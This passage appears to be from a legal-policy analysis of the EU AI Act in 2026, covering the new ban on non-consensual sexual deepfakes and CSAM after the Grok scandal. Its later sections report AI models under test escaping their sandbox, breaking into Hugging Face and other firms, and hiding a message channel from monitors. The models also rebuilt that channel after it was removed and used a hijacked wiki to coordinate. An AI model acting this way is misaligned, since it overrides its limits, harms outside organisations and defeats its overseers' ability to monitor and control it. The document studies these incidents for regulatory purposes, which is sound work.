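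These laws left a gap in regulating the tools that make the images. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supported a new ban because existing rules such as the DSA mainly address how the images spread on platforms. A website that makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph and sends it privately to a customer does not spread it on a platform. The EU is also closing part of this gap through criminal law. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, describes a provisional agreement of June 2026 to extend the 2011 directive to AI systems designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. Parliament and Council still have to adopt it formally.

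### What the new ban covers

The amended Article 5 contains two prohibitions. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images that show no real child.

A provider breaks the rules by marketing a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes to the system. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, not by producing it accidentally.

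Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed the second test for providers. Users needed only a short prompt and repeatedly got similar results, and the safeguards did not stop them. A company that releases an open image model is in a stronger position if users have to retrain the model before it can produce images that undress people.

The hardest cases will concern safeguards that block most attempts but not all. A filter that stops 99.9% of three million attempts would still let 3,000 images through. The Act requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but its recitals also accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it in line with the state of the art. The Commission's draft guidelines may clarify this, but the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began to apply (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar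 sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

The European Parliament and Council used a proportionality test, as in a rights case, to justify adding the ban to the Act's highest risk tier. They acknowledged in the recitals that it interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justified this interference by the ban's narrow wording and by the rights of the people depicted, including dignity, private life, data protection and the rights of the child. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions or images that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, and developers may still build image generators in general. For child sexual abuse material, there is also an exception for authorised police work and for testing whether a system complies.

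### How much of the speed was luck

Eleven months is fast for EU legislation, and that speed supports the view that risk tiers can adapt to a new harm. But although the Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III on its own, it cannot add banned practices to Article 5. It must keep Article 5 under review, but Parliament and the Council must pass a new law to change it.

By chance, a bill that could carry the ban was already under way. The Commission had proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, about six weeks before the scandal, according to the law firm Cooley. Lawmakers wanted to finish before August, when the high-risk requirements that the bill delayed would otherwise have taken effect, and this deadline gave supporters of a ban some leverage. EU governments added the ban to their position at the last minute after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole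 bill, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*. In Parliament, the Irish member Michael McNamara, who was responsible for the bill, led the push for the ban (Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*).

A rough calculation shows what the coincidence was worth. Suppose the Commission had instead proposed a separate ban on 1 February 2026:

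- At the speed of the 2026 amendments, which took 378 days from proposal to the start of the ban, it would have applied from mid-February 2027.
- At the speed of the original Act, whose first bans applied three years and nine months after the proposal, it would have applied from November 2029.

Adding the ban to the open bill therefore saved between two and a half months and almost three years. The lower figure is more plausible for a short ban with wide support. A new category for loss of control over AI would probably take longer to add, because experts disagree about the danger and lawmakers would find the category harder to define.

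### Whether a new category was necessary

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. For Grok on X, the evidence favours better enforcement. The DSA already required X to look for this kind of risk, and eight months before the ban applied, the Amsterdam court could already order xAI and X to stop. The ban also cannot be applied to what the companies did in January, so the outcome for those images depends entirely on older laws.

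But enforcement under older laws was slow too. The order against Grok's images took twelve weeks and covered one country, whereas the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT ten days after a software bug. The DSA is also an awkward example of a rights-based alternative, because its user threshold is typical of tiered regulation. Only its open-ended description of risks resembles rights law, and that description allowed it to cover Grok without an amendment.

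The new category makes more difference for small websites that exist only to make fake nude images of people. An analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), found that leading sites of this kind together received just over six million visits from the EU in October. None is close to the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users. The AI Act's ban applies to them whatever their size, and Cooley notes that the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market.

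### The first days of the ban

The ban is also hardest to enforce against those small sites. On the day it took effect, nine of the ten leading ones were still online, and the other, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but in the previous week 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. Such measures could cut an operator off from its customers even if it ignores the law.

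The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, says that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €700 million, but a small website with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000. An operator that hides its identity may avoid paying the fine altogether.

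The AI Office supervises Grok on X because X is a very large platform. Under the recitals of the 2026 amendments, officials should start with the platform's own DSA risk assessment, and X had left Grok out of its assessment. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the ban separately. But officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, so the AI Office may have to ask X again for evidence the Commission already holds.

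## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face: the first test of the systemic-risk rules

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its AI models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They harmed another company while still being tested internally, whereas Grok was already a public product when its users made sexualised images with it. The break-in was the first serious test of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and the models were real versions of the hypothetical model that finds software flaws.

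### The break-in and its warning signs

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. To test the models' full hacking abilities, researchers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, but they had given the models no direct access to the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, apparently without any human instruction, and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

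The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, and used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

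Nobody was injured, and the known financial harm was limited. But the case involved two of the four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice must assess, cyber offence and loss of control. Similar access to a hospital's systems could have endangered patients.

OpenAI had some warning of the break-in. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. According to the talk, copies of a model that should have worked separately had begun to share what they found. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. OpenAI removed the channel the copies were using, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed cooperation eventually led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

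In parts of their written reasoning, the models appear to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate, but the monitors had to find these passages among millions of test runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would raise 10,000 false alarms in ten million runs.

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused the development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta reported a similar incident.

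### Which incidents developers must report

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen credentials and copied code do not clearly meet this definition.

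The more specific Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI knew this by 21 July, so its five days ended by 26 July, a week before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules.

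Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If so, OpenAI may well have met the deadline, but the public does not know when the company first connected its models with the attack.

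OpenAI filed a second report about its agents' takeover of a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months in spring 2026, the agents wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. The Commission did not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI delayed filing it.

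The wiki incident seems even further from the legal definition, since nobody has shown measurable harm. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. The Code encourages such reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also requires signatories to consider "near misses" when they reassess risks, although the Act never mentions near misses and companies do not have to report each one.

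American law has a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident in these laws require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials would often need the report to find out whether an incident meets that condition. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose that companies report whatever would change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures.

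### What the Commission can do

The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, although the duties had already applied for a year. A company facing a fine for what it did in July could argue that the Commission did not yet have the power to fine it.

The powers are in four articles:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
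|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Several rounds of questions |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and even its source code | None announced |
| 93 | Request safety measures, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

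According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if such an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. An evaluation could be difficult in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

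The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage limit applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the sanction for refusing is a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that fines are the AI Office's strongest power. He also said that it cannot restrict models from the European market, which goes too far given Article 93. Withdrawal would have done nothing about the prototype, however, because it was never on sale.

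Staffing is a further limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

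### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor the use of released models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which developers received the safety questions.

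The requests were general questions about compliance, not an investigation of the break-ins. On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that they also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the same day that Brussels was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

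In November the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged the EU to go beyond questions and use all its powers if necessary. The groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and called for officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

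On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". More than four months after OpenAI's announcement, no authority had decided whether either company had broken the AI Act.

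### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Commission may also lack the power to punish the break-in. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because the prototype was unreleased and the test was internal.

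The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The models did affect the real world, but OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face's servers, so the escape fits this definition poorly.

A better argument for applying the Act starts with its definition of "placing on the market": first making a model available for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines give use for a company's internal processes as an example. Under recital 97, internal use is exempt only if it is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A recital cannot override a law's articles, but it can guide a court in interpreting them.

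Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds another argument more persuasive. A powerful model is rarely very useful on its own, so a company usually builds it into a system that can run programs and search files. Under the same recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company can put a system into service for its own use, so its internal models could fall under the Act without any public release.

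The third argument relies on the duty to manage risk throughout a model's life. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use, and the Code states that this duty applies before release. These words would make little sense if developers could ignore everything that happens during testing. However, Pistillo warns that even if developers have duties before releasing a model the Act covers, the Act may not cover a model that nobody will ever release.

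These arguments do not apply equally to the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already for sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, so its test took place after it reached the market. OpenAI could reply that the version with fewer safeguards was a separate research model. This reply is weak because it would let a developer escape its duties by switching off the safeguards, which makes a model more dangerous.

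The prototype is a harder case. If OpenAI only tested it, Article 2(8) probably excludes it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads that exclusion as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external. If employees also used the prototype for ordinary work, such as writing code, Pistillo's argument would apply. OpenAI's description of it as an "internal-only research prototype" does not establish which was the case. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, although a company would struggle to rely on this if the research served its next commercial product.

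The Act covers use in the EU, and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will apply this to internal models. A prototype used only by employees in California might not be on the EU market, even on the broadest view of internal use. The Commission therefore had reason to ask which incidents affected the EU, although harm in Europe does not by itself prove that OpenAI had placed the model on the EU market.

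The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky said lawmakers need to update the Act if the exemption covers models that escape from tests. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, argued instead that the Act already applies once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

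The Commission can still question OpenAI and Anthropic despite the dispute, because both sell other models in the EU and have duties for those. The dispute would matter if the Commission tried to fine OpenAI for how it handled the prototype. A case based on GPT-5.6 Sol would be safer, because the Act clearly covers that model in its released form.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

The Act's scope matters more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. OpenAI's prototype was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the company sold. Pistillo cites a May 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Arnold and Llerena think this gap may grow as companies use AI to speed up their research. They also think internal models may run with fewer safeguards, especially during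 tests.

If the Act applied only after release, a company that withheld a model because it was too dangerous would avoid the duties for that model. But the break-in at Hugging Face shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Internal use can also last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

There are good reasons for some research exemption. A developer may train many experimental versions of a model, and fully assessing the risks of each would take time away from the few that are dangerous. Strict duties triggered by a worrying test result could also encourage companies to test less. Arnold and Llerena suggest avoiding this with regular, confidential reports on non-public models and minimum requirements for testing, so that a company cannot reduce its duties by testing less carefully.

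Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as passenger flights. An aircraft maker can still test an uncertified aircraft, but it cannot treat a crash as an internal matter. The Commission could introduce similar reporting for AI without new legislation by clarifying in the Code or in guidance how companies should report incidents during tests. But guidance could not give investigators powers that the Act does not provide, so stronger duties for models under test might need an amendment.

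### What rights-based law offered

Rights-based law has no general exemption for unreleased models, but it is poorly suited to the harm at Hugging Face. Fundamental rights mainly protect people and companies against the state, and here one private company's models had broken into another's systems. Hugging Face would have to claim damages under ordinary civil law and show that OpenAI was at fault and caused a measurable loss, such as the cost of investigating the attack and replacing credentials.

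Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Intent would matter in a criminal case, since hacking offences generally require it and no employee appears to have told the models to attack. Delangue also asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study it (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*), a broader remedy than a court would be likely to order.

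Data protection law would apply if the models had accessed personal data about people in Europe, whether or not OpenAI had released the models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Hugging Face said the attack affected a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. If these included personal data, Hugging Face would normally have had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. The first duty would thus fall on Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, which would also have to show that its security had been adequate.

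It is less clear whether OpenAI had duties for the same data. The GDPR places most duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and OpenAI had not decided to collect anything from Hugging Face. But an authority could argue that OpenAI chose to run the test and was responsible for securing it. People whose data the models took could claim compensation, but they would have to prove damage. The GDPR does not cover claims for stolen code or for the danger of a future attack.

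The state's duty to protect life covers private activities and contains no exemption for research. Nobody's life was in danger at Hugging Face, so the break-in probably did not violate this duty, but it made later harm more foreseeable. If a model under test broke into a European hospital in 2027, the government could hardly argue that the risk was unknown. If a patient died, a relative would still have to show what the government could reasonably have done about a test in another country.

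### Warning before the event and remedy after it

The AI Act gave developers more reason to look for the danger than rights law did. The Code required OpenAI to assess its released models for cyber offence and loss of control, and the test that went wrong was the kind such an assessment needs. Before July, Hugging Face had no reason to suspect that another company's experiment threatened it, so a rights case against OpenAI would have had neither a claimant nor evidence.

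But the warning did not reach anyone who could have used it. OpenAI knew that its models were cooperating in ways it had not intended, and that they had restored their shared channel after OpenAI removed it. The Act does not clearly require a developer to report such behaviour before an outsider suffers harm, and the Commission had no enforcement powers at the time. A duty to report serious near misses during tests would have given the AI Office a chance to ask for stronger containment before the attack, though its small team might not have acted in time.

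The two bodies of law offer different remedies after the event. The AI Office can demand evidence that Hugging Face would struggle to obtain, and its demands may lead both companies to change how they test future models. But the Commission must keep confidential information from its investigation secret, so Hugging Face could not simply use the companies' answers in a lawsuit. A civil court could make OpenAI pay for proven losses, which the AI Office cannot do, and any fine under Article 101 would not compensate Hugging Face.

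Neither route was quick. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT ten days after a software bug, but the AI Office took 34 days from OpenAI's announcement to send its first formal requests, partly because its powers began only after the announcement. The immediate danger ended because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI shut down the prototype. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume testing, because the Act does not require a developer to get the AI Office's approval after such an incident.
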